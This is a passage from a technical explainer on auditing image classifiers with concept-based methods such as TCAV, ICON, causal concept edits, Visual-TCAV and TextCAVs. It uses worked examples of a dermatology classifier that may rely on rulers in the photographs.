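Here S is the photograph's concept sensitivity and τ is the standard error of S, which measures how much S would vary with other example images. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and κ sets how steep the curve is. The new score is the average vote. With κ = 1 and a standard error of 0.2 for every photograph, the votes are as follows.

| Photograph | Vote with (0.6, 0.8) | Vote with (0.8, 0.6) |
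|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Score | 0.66 | 0.73 |

The gap between the two CAVs shrinks from 0.2 to 0.07. With κ = 1, each vote is the probability that the photograph's true sensitivity is positive, if the noise is normal and all values of the sensitivity were considered equally likely beforehand. The score is then the expected share of photographs whose true sensitivity is positive.

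In practice, the standard error differs between photographs because it depends on the gradient. For a difference of means, a program can compute it without repeating the whole procedure. It takes the dot product of the photograph's gradient with the activations of every example image, which gives one number per image. The squared standard error is the variance of these numbers among the concept images divided by n_c, plus their variance among the random images divided by n_r. (If the program scales the CAV to length 1, it has to divide the standard error by the same length.)

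Unlike Wenkmann and Garreau, Schnoor and colleagues recommend using a limited supply of images to compute a single CAV. Splitting the images makes each CAV noisier and pulls the average score towards 0.5. Suppose a photograph's true sensitivity is 0.1 and the standard error is 0.2 when all the images are used. A yes-or-no vote is then positive 69% of the time. If the auditor splits the images into five sets, the standard error for each set is 0.45 and the vote is positive 59% of the time. Setting κ to 1/√(s − 1), which is 0.5 for five sets, gives the smooth score the same expected value as the average over s sets. Under the assumptions of the proof, the smooth score's variance is no larger than the average's.

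Schnoor and colleagues tested this on photographs of birds, using ten attributes, ten species and 250 draws of example images per setting. The smooth score varied less than the average over five sets, and the two gave almost the same ranking of concepts. The variance of every kind of score fell as the number of images grew, though more slowly than 1/N, so the levelling-off that Wenkmann and Garreau observed does not always occur.

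A single CAV with smooth votes probably suits the clinic better, since ruler photographs are scarce. But the auditor still has to report the mean sensitivity, because the smooth score measures certainty rather than strength. A sensitivity of only 0.002 gets a vote of 1 if its standard error is 0.0002.

### The choice of layer

Nicolson and colleagues asked whether CAVs from two layers can ever be equivalent. Let f be the part of the network that turns the activations a₁ of an earlier layer into those of a later one. The CAVs v₁ and v₂ are consistent if

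f(a₁ + v₁) = f(a₁) + v₂

for every image. The paper proves that this requires f to be a linear function plus one that repeats itself exactly with every step of v₁, which is unlikely in a real network. A single ReLU shows the difficulty. Adding 1 to its input raises the output by 1 if the input was 2, but leaves the output unchanged if the input was −3. No single v₂ fits both cases.

Nicolson and colleagues compared the CAVs for stripes in two layers of a ResNet-50. The mismatch was smaller than for random vectors, but it stayed above zero even when they optimised the second CAV to reduce it. They suspect that CAVs in different layers capture different components of the same concept.

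Scores from different layers can therefore conflict even when the concept is easy to detect throughout the network. A linear classifier detected stripes with more than 96% accuracy in every layer tested, but only the scores from a late layer suggested that stripes matter for tigers and leopards. Nicolson and colleagues also trained networks on Elements, a set of computer-generated pictures of simple shapes. In one of these networks, the score from one layer indicated that crosses count towards the class "solid red squares", while the score from the next layer indicated that they count against it.

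They measure how often this happens with

consistency = |2 × (share of layers with a score above the random level) − 1|

which is 1 if all the layers agree and 0 if they are evenly split. The average was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for a selection of ImageNet classes and concepts. In 23% and 14% of cases respectively it was 0.5 or less, which means that at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest. An auditor who tests several layers, as Nicolson and colleagues recommend, should choose them in advance and report all of them, since otherwise it is easy to pick the layer that gives the expected answer.

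### The choice of example images

Wenkmann and Garreau report that Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) found in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-Based Explanations* that CAVs for the same concept can have a low cosine similarity when the example images come from different datasets. A ruler score from one hospital's photographs may therefore not hold for another's. The simplest check is to collect a second set of ruler photographs independently and compare both the CAVs and the scores.

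Nicolson and colleagues found a related problem with a ResNet-50 they trained to recognise melanoma in ISIC 2019 photographs. They used 70 examples per concept. With random comparison images, the linear classifiers recognised clinical signs such as streaks with only 50–65% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 60–75% when the comparison images were photographs that experts had labelled as lacking the sign. For rulers, dark corners and dark borders, accuracy was 80–90%.

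This makes it hard to compare rulers with clinical signs. If rulers have a significant score and streaks do not, the classifier may rely more on rulers than on streaks, or the CAV for streaks may represent them too poorly to produce a significant score.

The position of the concept in the examples matters too. If the rulers all lie along the left edge, the CAV may stand for "ruler on the left". In a convolutional layer, the CAV has one entry for each channel k at each grid position p, so an auditor can check this by mapping its length at every position:

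length(p) = √(Σₖ vₖ(p)²)

Nicolson and colleagues found that these maps were uniform when the concept could appear anywhere in the example images, and uneven when it always appeared in the same part. An average over many CAVs can look uniform even if the individual maps do not, so single maps are worth checking too. The maps do not work for transformers, although some preliminary evidence suggests that transformer CAVs can also depend on position.

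The effect can also help show whether a network relies on a concept's position. For a network trained to recognise "striped triangles on the left", the concept "stripes on the left" had a high score, while the score for "stripes on the right" often did not differ from that of random vectors. A clinic could compare rulers at the edge with rulers near the lesion in the same way. An auditor who wants a CAV for rulers in general should vary the rulers' position or average each channel over the grid.

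Someone can also tamper with the example images. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (Brown and Kvinge, 2022) showed that subtle alterations to the examples can make an important concept look unimportant, or the reverse. If the company that sells a classifier also supplies the ruler photographs for the audit, the auditor should repeat the calculation with photographs from another source.

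### Directions distorted by noise

A linear classifier finds the direction that best separates the two groups, which may differ from the direction in which the concept changes the activations. Suppose one unit's activation is the amount of ruler plus noise from the lighting, and a second unit contains only the same noise. The best way to detect the ruler is to subtract the second unit from the first, because this cancels the noise. The CAV is then about (0.71, −0.71), although a ruler changes only the first unit.

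A network whose melanoma logit equals the second unit's activation does not use the ruler. Its gradient is (0, 1), so its sensitivity along this CAV is −0.71 for every photograph. The TCAV score is therefore 0, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that rulers lower the network's melanoma logit.

*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with pattern-based CAVs, which capture how the activations change with the concept rather than the boundary that best separates the groups. For a concept that is either present or absent, Schnoor and colleagues give the pattern-based CAV as the difference between the two groups' mean activations. In the example, this difference is (1, 0), which correctly gives a sensitivity of 0.

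It is unclear how much the distortion matters in practice, because different methods produced very similar CAVs in Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments. But the difference of means is also the fastest method, so an auditor has little reason to use another.

### Concepts that occur together

A difference of means includes everything that distinguishes the two groups of photographs, so it can give a misleading concept score. Take classifier B, which ignores rulers. Its logit is 1 + 3a₁ + 0a₂, where a₁ is the darkness of the lesion and a₂ is the brightness of the spot beside it. Suppose melanomas have an average darkness of 0.7 and benign moles 0.4. If 80% of the photographs with a ruler but only 20% of those without one show melanomas, the average darkness is 0.64 with a ruler and 0.46 without. The spot's average brightness is 0.9 with a ruler and 0.5 without.

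The difference of means is (0.18, 0.4), so the CAV is (0.41, 0.91). Classifier B's gradient is (3, 0), which gives every photograph a sensitivity of about 1.2 and the class a TCAV score of 1. Classifier B therefore gets the highest possible ruler score even though it doesn't use rulers, and repeating the calculation with more photographs of the same kind would not change the score.

The auditor can avoid this by computing the difference separately among melanomas and among benign moles, then averaging the two. The darkness cancels within each group, so the CAV becomes (0, 1) and the sensitivity is 0. Schnoor and colleagues used the same idea as a reference in their bird experiment, because an attribute can be common in some species and rare in others. The share of photographs with positive sensitivity could differ considerably between the pooled and species-balanced directions. They note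 that smoothing the votes cannot remove this kind of confounding.

Balancing the diagnoses leaves other correlations in place, such as the one between rulers and pen marks. Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing the cosine similarity between the CAVs of related concepts. In Elements, the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" became more similar as the two concepts occurred together more often. When they always occurred together, the CAVs were nearly as similar as two CAVs for the same concept. CAVs for concepts that exclude each other often had a negative similarity, so a CAV for "red" also represents "not blue" and "not green". In the earlier clinic example, the ruler CAV (0.6, 0.8) and the pen-mark CAV (1, 0) have a similarity of 0.6, so each concept's score may include the effect of the other concept.

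Entanglement can raise a TCAV score. In one version of Elements, triangles were the only red shapes, and the class "striped triangles" had a high score for red although colour is not part of its definition. Nicolson and colleagues consider this misleading, because the network correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles and so probably did not use red. But red always indicates a triangle in this dataset, so a network could treat red as weak evidence for the class without making a mistake. Testing the network on images with a red striped square and no triangle would show whether it uses red.

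### Scoring all the concepts together

Rane and colleagues argue that these errors come from analysing one concept at a time. Their method, ICON, divides the variance of a layer's activations among all the concepts on a list, the diagnosis, and an unexplained remainder:

Σ importance of each variable + unexplained share = 1

It works as follows.

1. A program rescales every concept, the diagnosis and every activation to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
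2. It looks for a weighted mixture of the concepts and the diagnosis, and a weighted mixture of the activations, that have the largest possible covariance. This technique is called partial least squares.
3. It subtracts what this pair explains and looks for the next pair, until a new pair adds less than 1% of the total squared covariance.
4. For each pair, it ranks the variables by their weight in the mixture and adds them to a regression one at a time. Each variable gets credit only for variance that the higher-ranked ones have not already explained.
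5. It adds up each variable's credit over all the pairs.

To test ICON, Rane and colleagues trained a VGG-16 on ISIC 2019 photographs after removing the 795 that showed a microscope lens. They then pasted an artificial lens artefact into 10–90% of the melanoma photographs used for the audit, which produced correlations between the artefact and melanoma of 0.30 to 0.94. The network had never seen the artefact in training. In the last two layers, ICON assigned the artefact less than 1% of the total importance at every level of correlation. A linear probe, which scores a concept by how well a linear model can predict it from the activations, assigned the artefact up to 12%. The scores from standard and pattern-based CAVs stayed high and varied without a clear trend.

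These percentages are shares among 18 variables (nine artefacts and nine diagnoses), so an even split would give each about 5.6%. The probe's 12% is about twice that.

A second test used a network that had learned to rely on the lens artefact and audited it for a timestamp that was absent from its training data. As the timestamp's correlation with the lens artefact rose from 0.32 to 0.95, ICON's value again stayed below 1%. The pattern-based CAV gave about 9%, and the standard CAV fluctuated between 0.5% and 11%.

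A method that always returned zero would pass both tests, so Rane and colleagues also trained networks on data with the lens artefact in 0–90% of the melanomas. As this share increased, ICON's value for the artefact in the logits rose from about 0 to 43%. The best independent support for ICON comes from a network trained on brain scans, which distinguished binge drinkers from other people with 60.0% accuracy. ICON attributed the network's output mainly to sex. When Rane and colleagues retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, its accuracy fell to 53.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

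### How far to trust ICON

Rane and colleagues ran these comparisons themselves, though some of them had also developed the pattern-based CAVs that did worse. Three features of the design may have helped ICON.

The skin-lesion tests treat the correct value as zero whenever the network never saw the artefact in training. But a network can react to a dark ring around the picture without having learned about it, and a sensitivity score should register that reaction. The tests also used the last two layers, and TCAV works badly at layers with only a linear step left before the logit. In a simulation with 90 small networks, ICON's error in the hidden layers was clearly the lowest of eight methods (0.22 compared with 0.39 for the next best in the layer before the logit). But the correct answers in that simulation were shares of variance, which ICON measures and CAVs do not.

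A more serious concern for the clinic is that ICON can hide a real shortcut, because it gives shared variance to the strongest variable. Suppose a classifier's logit is the lesion's appearance plus 0.3 times the ruler, where both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The diagnosis has a correlation of 0.7 with the appearance and 0.9 with the ruler, which are otherwise unrelated. If half of the photographs contain a ruler, adding one raises the logit by 0.6, or half the logit's standard deviation.

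| | Diagnosis | Ruler | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis first, as in ICON | 64% | 1% | 35% |
| Ruler first | 6% | 59% | 35% |

ICON puts the diagnosis first because its correlation with the logit is slightly higher (0.80 compared with 0.77). The ruler then gets only 1%, about the same as the lens artefact, which was absent from the network's training data. The test in which ICON detected the lens artefact doesn't rule this out, because it used photographs with a correlation of only 0.30.

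If the auditor instead chooses photographs in which rulers are unrelated to both the diagnosis and the lesion's appearance, the ruler concept gets a score of 8% for the same classifier. Auditors should therefore balance their photographs before using ICON, just as they should for a CAV.

Rane and colleagues acknowledge other limits of ICON. It finds only listed concepts that the activations represent linearly. The unexplained share can indicate that something is missing, but not what. That share was about 80% or more in every hidden layer of the skin-lesion networks, and about 55% in the logits of the network that had never seen the artefact. The percentages for the lens artefact and the timestamp exclude this share. ICON also measures only correlations, so its results need to be confirmed by a test that changes the data or the model.

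### Scores from a network with random weights

The weight test for saliency maps also applies to concept scores. A concept such as a ruler can be easy to detect in an untrained network, because even random filters respond to its edges. High accuracy from the linear classifier therefore doesn't show that the network learned anything about rulers during training.

The TCAV score of an untrained network need not be near 0.5. For example, a layer might have two units, followed only by a linear step with the random weights 1 and −0.5. With the ruler CAV (0.6, 0.8), every photograph then has a sensitivity of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the score is 1. If the random weights are −1 and 0.5, the score is 0. Repeating the calculation with new comparison images hardly changes the CAV, so both scores would be highly significant under the usual t-test. The t-test only checks whether the result depends on the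 choice of images, not whether it depends on training.

A score of 1 at such a layer is not evidence of a learned shortcut, since about half of random networks would also produce it. In earlier layers, gradients differ between photographs but may still be similar within a class, so extreme scores could be common there too. The mean sensitivity can better separate trained from random networks if the auditor multiplies it by the distance between the two group averages and divides the result by the standard deviation of the logits. The trained network's value should lie outside the range of the random networks' values.

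The test is worth running in two ways. Randomising only the layers after the chosen one leaves the CAV unchanged, so any change in the score comes from how the later layers use the chosen layer's activations. Randomising the whole network also changes those activations, so the auditor has to compute a new CAV.

Rane and colleagues did something similar with ICON, using a network that estimates age from brain scans. They applied ICON before training, early in training and at the end. Early in training, the concepts explained only a small share of the variance, most of it through the patient's position in the scanner. Age became the dominant concept as training progressed, so ICON's values do depend on what the network has learned. Their skin-lesion experiment also resembles the test with shuffled labels, because the network could not have learned a link between the lens artefact and melanoma.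 CAV scores that stay high for such a network are a warning, even if the network does react to the artefact to some extent.

### A checklist for concept scores

The numbers below are rules of thumb.

1. Before computing anything, choose at least three layers, each with a nonlinear step between it and the output. Explain the melanoma logit minus the benign logit, and decide how large an effect would matter.

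2. Take the photographs with and without rulers from the same source. Vary the position of the rulers, and match the two groups for the size and darkness of the lesions.

3. Compute the CAV as a difference of means within each diagnosis, then average the two differences.

4. Check on photographs set aside for the purpose that the CAV separates rulers from non-rulers. Below about 70% accuracy, do not interpret the score.

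5. Look at the photographs that match the CAV most closely, and map the CAV's length over the grid. Hairs in most of the top photographs, or a map concentrated at one edge, mean that the examples need another look.

6. Repeat the calculation with a second, independently collected set of ruler photographs. Do not accept the set from anyone with an interest in the result.

7. Compute CAVs for pen marks, hairs and anything else that tends to appear with rulers. If one of them has a cosine similarity above about 0.5 with the ruler CAV, report the two concepts together or find photographs that contain only one of them.

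8. Report the smooth score, the mean effect in logits and the standard error for every layer, including layers that disagree.

9. Compare the mean effect with that of at least 19 copies of the network with random weights.

10. If training is possible, train one network on photographs without rulers and another with rulers pasted into most of the melanomas. The effect should be clearly larger for the second network.

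11. If annotations exist for many concepts, run ICON on balanced photographs and report the unexplained share. Do not take a value near zero as proof that the classifier ignores rulers.

12. If the ruler passes these checks, edit it out of some photographs and measure how the output changes before calling it a shortcut.

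## Other ways to measure reliance on a chosen concept

A concept score describes what happens when a layer's activations move a tiny step towards "ruler". It doesn't show how many of the clinic's diagnoses rulers change, how much a ruler contributed to one patient's result, or where in the photograph the network found it. Several other methods address these questions. They differ in what the auditor must supply and in the kind of known answer researchers have used to check them.

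| Method | What the auditor supplies | What comes out | What researchers checked it against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the photographs | Edits that change only the concept | Change in the output | Exact edits of artificial images |
| Integrated conceptual sensitivity | Example images and a baseline | Contribution to one prediction | Models with a cue known to be irrelevant |
| Visual-TCAV | Example images | Contribution and location | Photographs with misleading tags |
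| Concept relevance propagation | A channel of the network | Contribution and location | A user study with a planted border |
| CAVs from text | A word or sentence | Concept sensitivity | A deliberately biased training set |
| Concept bottleneck model | Concept labels for the training images | A weight for each concept | Concept labels on new images |

### Removing the ruler from ten photographs

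Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the effect of a concept on a classifier f as

effect = E[f(image) | do(concept present)] − E[f(image) | do(concept absent)]

E stands for an average. The "do" means that someone adds the concept to the image or removes it, leaving everything else unchanged. Comparing archive photographs with and without rulers would not isolate the effect of the ruler, because the two groups also differ in how dark the lesions are. The calculation uses only the classifier's outputs, so it works even if the supplier keeps the weights secret.

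Suppose an editor replaces the ruler with skin in ten photographs. As a control, the editor takes a second copy of each original, leaves the ruler in place, and replaces an equally large patch of bare skin with new skin. The table gives the melanoma logit minus the benign logit.

| Photograph | With ruler | Ruler removed | Drop | Drop after control edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
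| 2 | 0.6 | −0.5 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 0.3 | −1.2 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| 5 | −0.4 | −1.3 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| 7 | −1.8 | −2.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 0.9 | 1.1 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| 9 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Average | | | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The average drop is 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.54 and a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5 to 1.3. The control edit accounts for 0.10 of this, so about 0.8 comes from the ruler. The label changes from melanoma to benign in three of the ten photographs (2, 4 and 10), or 30%, but with so few photographs the true share could be from about 7% to 65%.

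Goyal and colleagues measure the effect in probabilities, which can understate reliance. The melanoma logit drops by 0.8 for both photograph 3 and photograph 10, but the probability of melanoma falls by only 0.04 for photograph 3 and by 0.20 for photograph 10. It makes sense to report the change in logits as a measure of reliance and the changed labels as a measure of the consequences.

### When an edit changes something else

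The control edit shows whether the classifier reacts to the texture of the artificial skin, but it can't detect every side effect. If the ruler covered part of the lesion's border, the editor has to invent that part, and the classifier may respond to the invented border.

Adding a ruler has the opposite problem, because the ruler may cover clinically informative features, as Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) warn in *Reveal to Revise*. They located rulers automatically by multiplying a photograph's activations by a ruler CAV and passing the products back to the pixels with LRP. They then cut out the rulers and pasted them into ISIC 2019 photographs, which lowered a VGG-16's accuracy from 80.1% to 68.7%. Next, they retrained the network's last layers with a penalty on using skin markers, adhesive bandages and rulers. Accuracy on the photographs with pasted rulers rose only to 71.8%, still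 8 points below the accuracy on unaltered ones. Part of this gap could come from lesions hidden by the rulers, and pasting a patch of skin in the same place would show how large that part is.

Goyal and colleagues also tried a conditional variational autoencoder for concepts that are hard to edit by hand. This generative model compresses an image into a short code, then rebuilds it using the code and labels for the class and the concept. In one version, they generated pairs of images from the same random code, one with the concept and one without. In the other, they encoded a real image, generated a copy with the concept switched, and compared the classifier's outputs for the copy and the original.

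They tested both versions on two sets of images where they could compute the exact effect. One set showed horizontal or vertical bars, with the color red as the concept. The other showed bathrooms and showers, with a pasted object as the concept. The percentages are the share of each class's training images that contained the concept.

| | Exact effect | Generated pairs | Original and generated copy | TCAV score |
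|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars, 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| Bars, 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Bars, 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Rooms, 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| Rooms, 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1.00 |

The generated pairs came close to the exact effect. The comparison with real images often underestimated it, once giving 0.04 instead of 0.39, and a clinic would need this comparison for its own photographs. Part of the error may arise because only one image in each of these pairs has been through the generator. Comparing two generated copies, one with the ruler and one without, would avoid that. The TCAV scores in the last column are a poor guide to the size of the effect, even when measured from the neutral score of 0.5.

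A generator can also learn the same correlations as the classifier. In the clinic's archive, rulers appear mostly beside melanomas, so a generator trained on it may darken the lesion whenever it adds a ruler. Goyal and colleagues propose two checks. Switching the class label itself should have a large effect, and switching a meaningless label that they assigned at random should have none. On coloured digits, switching the class label had an effect of 0.152, out of a possible maximum of about 0.2, and switching the random label had an effect of 0.003. Failing either check suggests that the estimate is badly wrong, but an estimate can still be wrong after passing both. The random label is unrelated to everything else in the images, so switching it doesn't test whether the generator confuses rulers with dark lesions.

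Work from 2026 mostly uses diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise step by step. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which the user switches concepts on or off. A mask confines the edit to the relevant regions, and a penalty keeps the result close to the original. However, the classifier is part of the generator, so a clinic would still have to run its own classifier on the edited images.

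*Leveraging Foundation Models for Causal Generative Modeling* (2026) describes edits that deliberately change other concepts along with the chosen one. A model that handles both images and text works out which concepts would change as a consequence. If the user adds rain to a street, for example, the road should become wet. Removing a ruler should also remove its shadow, but it should not shrink the lesion, because large lesions lead clinicians to use rulers, not the other way round.

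*CASL* (2026) compares how much an edit changes the intended attribute with how much it changes others, using separate classifiers to score the attributes before and after the edit. An auditor can screen edits with a similar measure. For the clinic, the classifiers could score rulers, hairs, pen marks and lesion darkness, and the auditor would discard any edit that noticeably changed a score other than the ruler score.

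### A concept's contribution to one prediction

Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, combine CAVs with integrated gradients. Their score, integrated conceptual sensitivity, is

score = ((a − a′) · v) × ∫₀¹ ∇h(a′ + α(a − a′)) · v dα

Here a and a′ are the chosen layer's activations for the photograph and the baseline, v is the CAV, and h is the rest of the network. The first factor measures how much more strongly the "ruler" concept is present in a than in a′. The second is the average concept sensitivity along the path between a′ and a.

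One of their baselines is a − λv, the photograph's own activations with an amount λ of the concept removed. The score is then exactly h(a) − h(a − λv). For classifier A, the dark lesion with a ruler has activations (0.7, 0.9) in the shared layer, and an ideal ruler CAV is (0, 1). With λ = 0.4, the ruler's brightness falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the value for plain skin, and the melanoma logit falls from 3.1 to 1.9. The score is therefore 1.2, the same as for the edited photograph. This method edits the activations inside the network, so it needs no image editor, but its accuracy depends on how well the CAV represents the concept.

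Schrouff and colleagues tested the score on a network that classifies bars by orientation and ignores their colour. TCAV scores for colour were significant in two of three layers. The new score was close to 0 for colour and about 50% or −50% for orientation. On photographs of scenes with pasted objects, TCAV scores for irrelevant concepts jumped between 0 and 1, while the new score stayed near 0. The new score was less reliable with few example images. When the ratio of examples to activations fell from 30 to 0.1, the contrast between relevant and irrelevant concepts shrank from 45% to 15%.

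They also asked 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners to predict whether a network would label each of 40 pictures "zebra". Participants were 69% accurate without explanations, 65% with scores for the whole class, and 82% when they also had concept scores for each picture. The 82% figure probably overstates how well participants understood the network. Each concept score measures a contribution to the predicted probability, so participants could use large scores to guess the answer. Every concept score was zero, for example, for a cross between a zebra and a donkey that the network didn't label "zebra".

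### Visual-TCAV step by step

*Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) adds a map that shows where the network detects the concept. Suppose a layer has two channels and two positions, one on the lesion and one on the ruler. Channel 1 has activation 0 on the lesion and 3 on the ruler, and channel 2 has 2 on the lesion and 0 on the ruler.

1. Compute the CAV as a difference of means and average it over the grid, which leaves one number per channel. Let these be 4 and 1, so channel 1 is the main ruler channel.

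2. At each position, multiply the activations by these numbers, add up the products and set negative totals to zero. The lesion gets 4 × 0 + 1 × 2 = 2 and the ruler 4 × 3 + 1 × 0 = 12.

3. Rescale the totals so that 0 is a typical value for images without the concept and 1 a typical value for images with it, and cut off anything outside this range. If the typical values are 2 and 12, the concept map is (0, 1). It is the same for every class because no logit has entered the calculation yet.

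4. Compute integrated gradients for the melanoma logit at this layer, with a baseline of zeros. Let channel 2 contribute 0.8 at the lesion and channel 1 contribute 1.2 at the ruler, so the logit is 2.0 higher than for the baseline.

5. Drop any negative contributions and rescale the rest. Their new sum is the rise in the melanoma logit divided by the largest rise of any class. If melanoma has the largest rise, the sum is 1 and the contributions become 0.4 and 0.6.

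6. Divide the channel numbers from step 1 by the largest of them, which gives 1 and 0.25. Multiply each contribution by its channel's number and by the concept map, and add up the results: 0.4 × 0.25 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 × 1 = 0.6.

The ruler concept therefore gets a score of 0.6 for this photograph, and averaging over many photographs gives a score for the class. But step 5 makes the scores hard to compare. If the benign logit had risen by 4.0, the ruler's score would be 0.3, although it would still contribute 1.2 to the melanoma logit. The method also leaves out evidence against a class, and the scores of overlapping concepts don't add up to the whole prediction.

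De Santis and colleagues tested Visual-TCAV with a stricter version of the caption experiment. They trained networks on photographs of cucumbers, taxis and zebras, with a tag (a letter in a coloured square) on 0% to 100% of the pictures. They then tested the networks on photographs with the wrong letter, so that the object and the tag indicated different classes. Visual-TCAV's scores followed the networks' accuracy, whereas TCAV scores were high for both the object and the tag in the networks trained with tags. But both methods were applied at the last convolutional layer, which in these networks was apparently followed only by averaging and a linear step, and TCAV works worst at such a layer.

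One network had learned to predict "zebra" whenever an image contained neither of the other two tags. The zebra tag correctly scored near zero, so an auditor who tested only that tag would have missed the network's reliance on the absence of the other two.

### Concepts taken from the network's own channels

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) introduces concept relevance propagation, an extension of LRP. The method passes the class score back to a chosen layer, sets the shares of all channels except one to zero, and passes the remaining share on to the pixels. The resulting map shows where that channel's contribution comes from, and the map's sum gives the contribution's size. To find out what the channel detects, a person looks at the images in which it contributed most.

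The auditor can't test for rulers directly but has to find a channel that responds to them, and there may not be one. In a VGG-16, Achtibat and colleagues found a channel that responded mainly to the letters of watermarks but also helped the network recognise spider webs and a puma's whiskers. The method's results also depend on the LRP rule it uses, and Sixt and colleagues showed that the results of some of these rules barely depend on the later layers.

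In a user study, participants had to judge whether a thick black border around a picture had affected the prediction. They knew about the border in advance.

| Correct answers | Border had an effect | Border had no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Concept relevance propagation | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

This supports the caption experiment's finding that people have trouble spotting a shortcut on an ordinary map. Participants who saw integrated gradients were the most confident and the least accurate. The comparison may have been unfair to that method, though, because with the usual black baseline its map is zero on a black border whatever the network does.

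### Curved and continuous concepts

Some concepts can't be represented by a single direction. For example, a unit's activation might be 1 for a white ruler, −1 for a black ruler and 0 without a ruler. If both colours are equally common, the average activation is 0 with or without rulers, so the difference of means is zero and there is no CAV.

Wenkmann and Garreau describe two generalisations. Concept activation regions, which Crabbé and van der Schaar proposed in 2022, use a kernel support vector machine, a classifier that can draw a curved boundary. Here the region would include activations near 1 and near −1. Wenkmann and Garreau found that these regions become more stable with more random images, in much the same way as CAVs do. But a region shows only that the concept is decodable, so finding out whether the network uses it takes a further step.

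Concept gradients replace the direction with a function g that gives the amount of the concept for any activations. The rate at which the logit h changes per unit of concept is then

rate = (∇h · ∇g) / (∇g · ∇g)

In the example, g(a) = a² is 1 for both colours of ruler and 0 without one. If the melanoma logit is 3a², its gradient is 6 for a white ruler and −6 for a black one, while the gradient of g is 2 and −2. The rate is 12/4 = 3 in both cases, so the method correctly gives both rulers the same effect. It fails at a = 0, where the gradient of g is zero. A flexible function also needs more example images than a linear one, or it may overfit them.

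Other concepts, such as a colour cast or the asymmetry of a lesion, come in degrees. Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller proposed regression concept vectors for tissue images in 2018. The auditor measures the concept in each example image and fits a linear regression that predicts the measurement from the activations, instead of separating two groups. If the predicted strength of a bluish cast is 2a₁ + a₂ plus a constant, and a photograph's melanoma logit has the gradient (1, 2), the formula above gives (1 × 2 + 2 × 1)/(2² + 1²) = 0.8 logits per unit of cast.

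This lets us score colour casts and asymmetry, which masks can't isolate. A program can measure a colour cast, but a dermatologist would probably have to rate asymmetry. Noise shared between units can distort the regression, just as it can distort an ordinary CAV. The pattern-based alternative uses the covariance of each activation with the measurement.

### Concepts given in words

Collecting ruler photographs takes time, and labelling images of clinical signs requires an expert. *TextCAVs* (Nicolson, Gal and Noble, 2024) replaces these images with a written description of the concept. The method relies on CLIP or a similar network, which turns images and texts into vectors that lie close together when they match.

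1. Run a set of photographs through both CLIP and the classifier. The photographs need no concept labels.
2. Fit a linear map that turns CLIP's vector for a photograph into the classifier's activations, and another that goes back. The fitting also penalises round trips that don't return to the starting point, for texts as well as images.
3. Give CLIP the word "ruler" and use the first map to turn its text vector into a CAV for the classifier.
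4. Multiply this CAV by the gradient of the melanoma logit, as in TCAV.

An auditor can score text descriptions of a concept at the layer just before the logits, where the gradient is the same for every photograph. Each text therefore gets one number per class, and the auditor can test hundreds of phrases quickly.

As a test, they trained a network on chest X-rays after removing every patient who had a collapsed lung but no medical device, such as a tube or a pacemaker. They then ranked 5,000 sentences from radiology reports by how sensitive the network was to them. Of the top 50 sentences for "collapsed lung", 44 mentioned devices and two related to the condition itself. For a network trained on the full data, the counts were 13 and 28.

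The method clearly responded to the planted shortcut, but the 13 sentences are harder to explain. The ordinary network may also rely on devices to some extent. Nicolson and colleagues mention noise in the gradients and errors in the map between the two networks as other possible causes.

Errors in the map matter especially for the ruler question. If CLIP does not separate rulers from dark lesions in skin photographs, the text "ruler" could produce a direction that mixes the two, as the unbalanced example photographs did when they made classifier B appear to rely on rulers. The score would then reflect what CLIP associates with the word. An auditor can compare the text CAV with one built from a few dozen ruler photographs, and repeat the calculation with a different image–text model. Generating example pictures from a text, as De Santis and colleagues did for some concepts, carries a similar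 risk, because the CAV depends on how the generator draws rulers.

### Models that predict through named concepts

The first part of a concept bottleneck model predicts a list of named concepts, and the second part predicts the diagnosis from those concepts alone, so the auditor does not have to search for concepts inside a finished network. If the second part is linear, its weights measure how much each concept counts. The auditor can also set the "ruler" concept to 0 and recompute the diagnosis.

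In the original design, someone has to label every training image for every concept. Ten concepts for the 25,331 photographs of ISIC 2019 would take 253,310 labels. Schnoor and colleagues mention a variant that converts an existing network without retraining it. This variant can use the similarity between a photograph's activations and a set of CAVs as the concept scores, and an image–text model can supply the CAVs. This saves most of the labelling, but any faults in the CAVs carry over to the scores. Both methods produce a new model, and its weights are not evidence about the classifier the clinic already uses.

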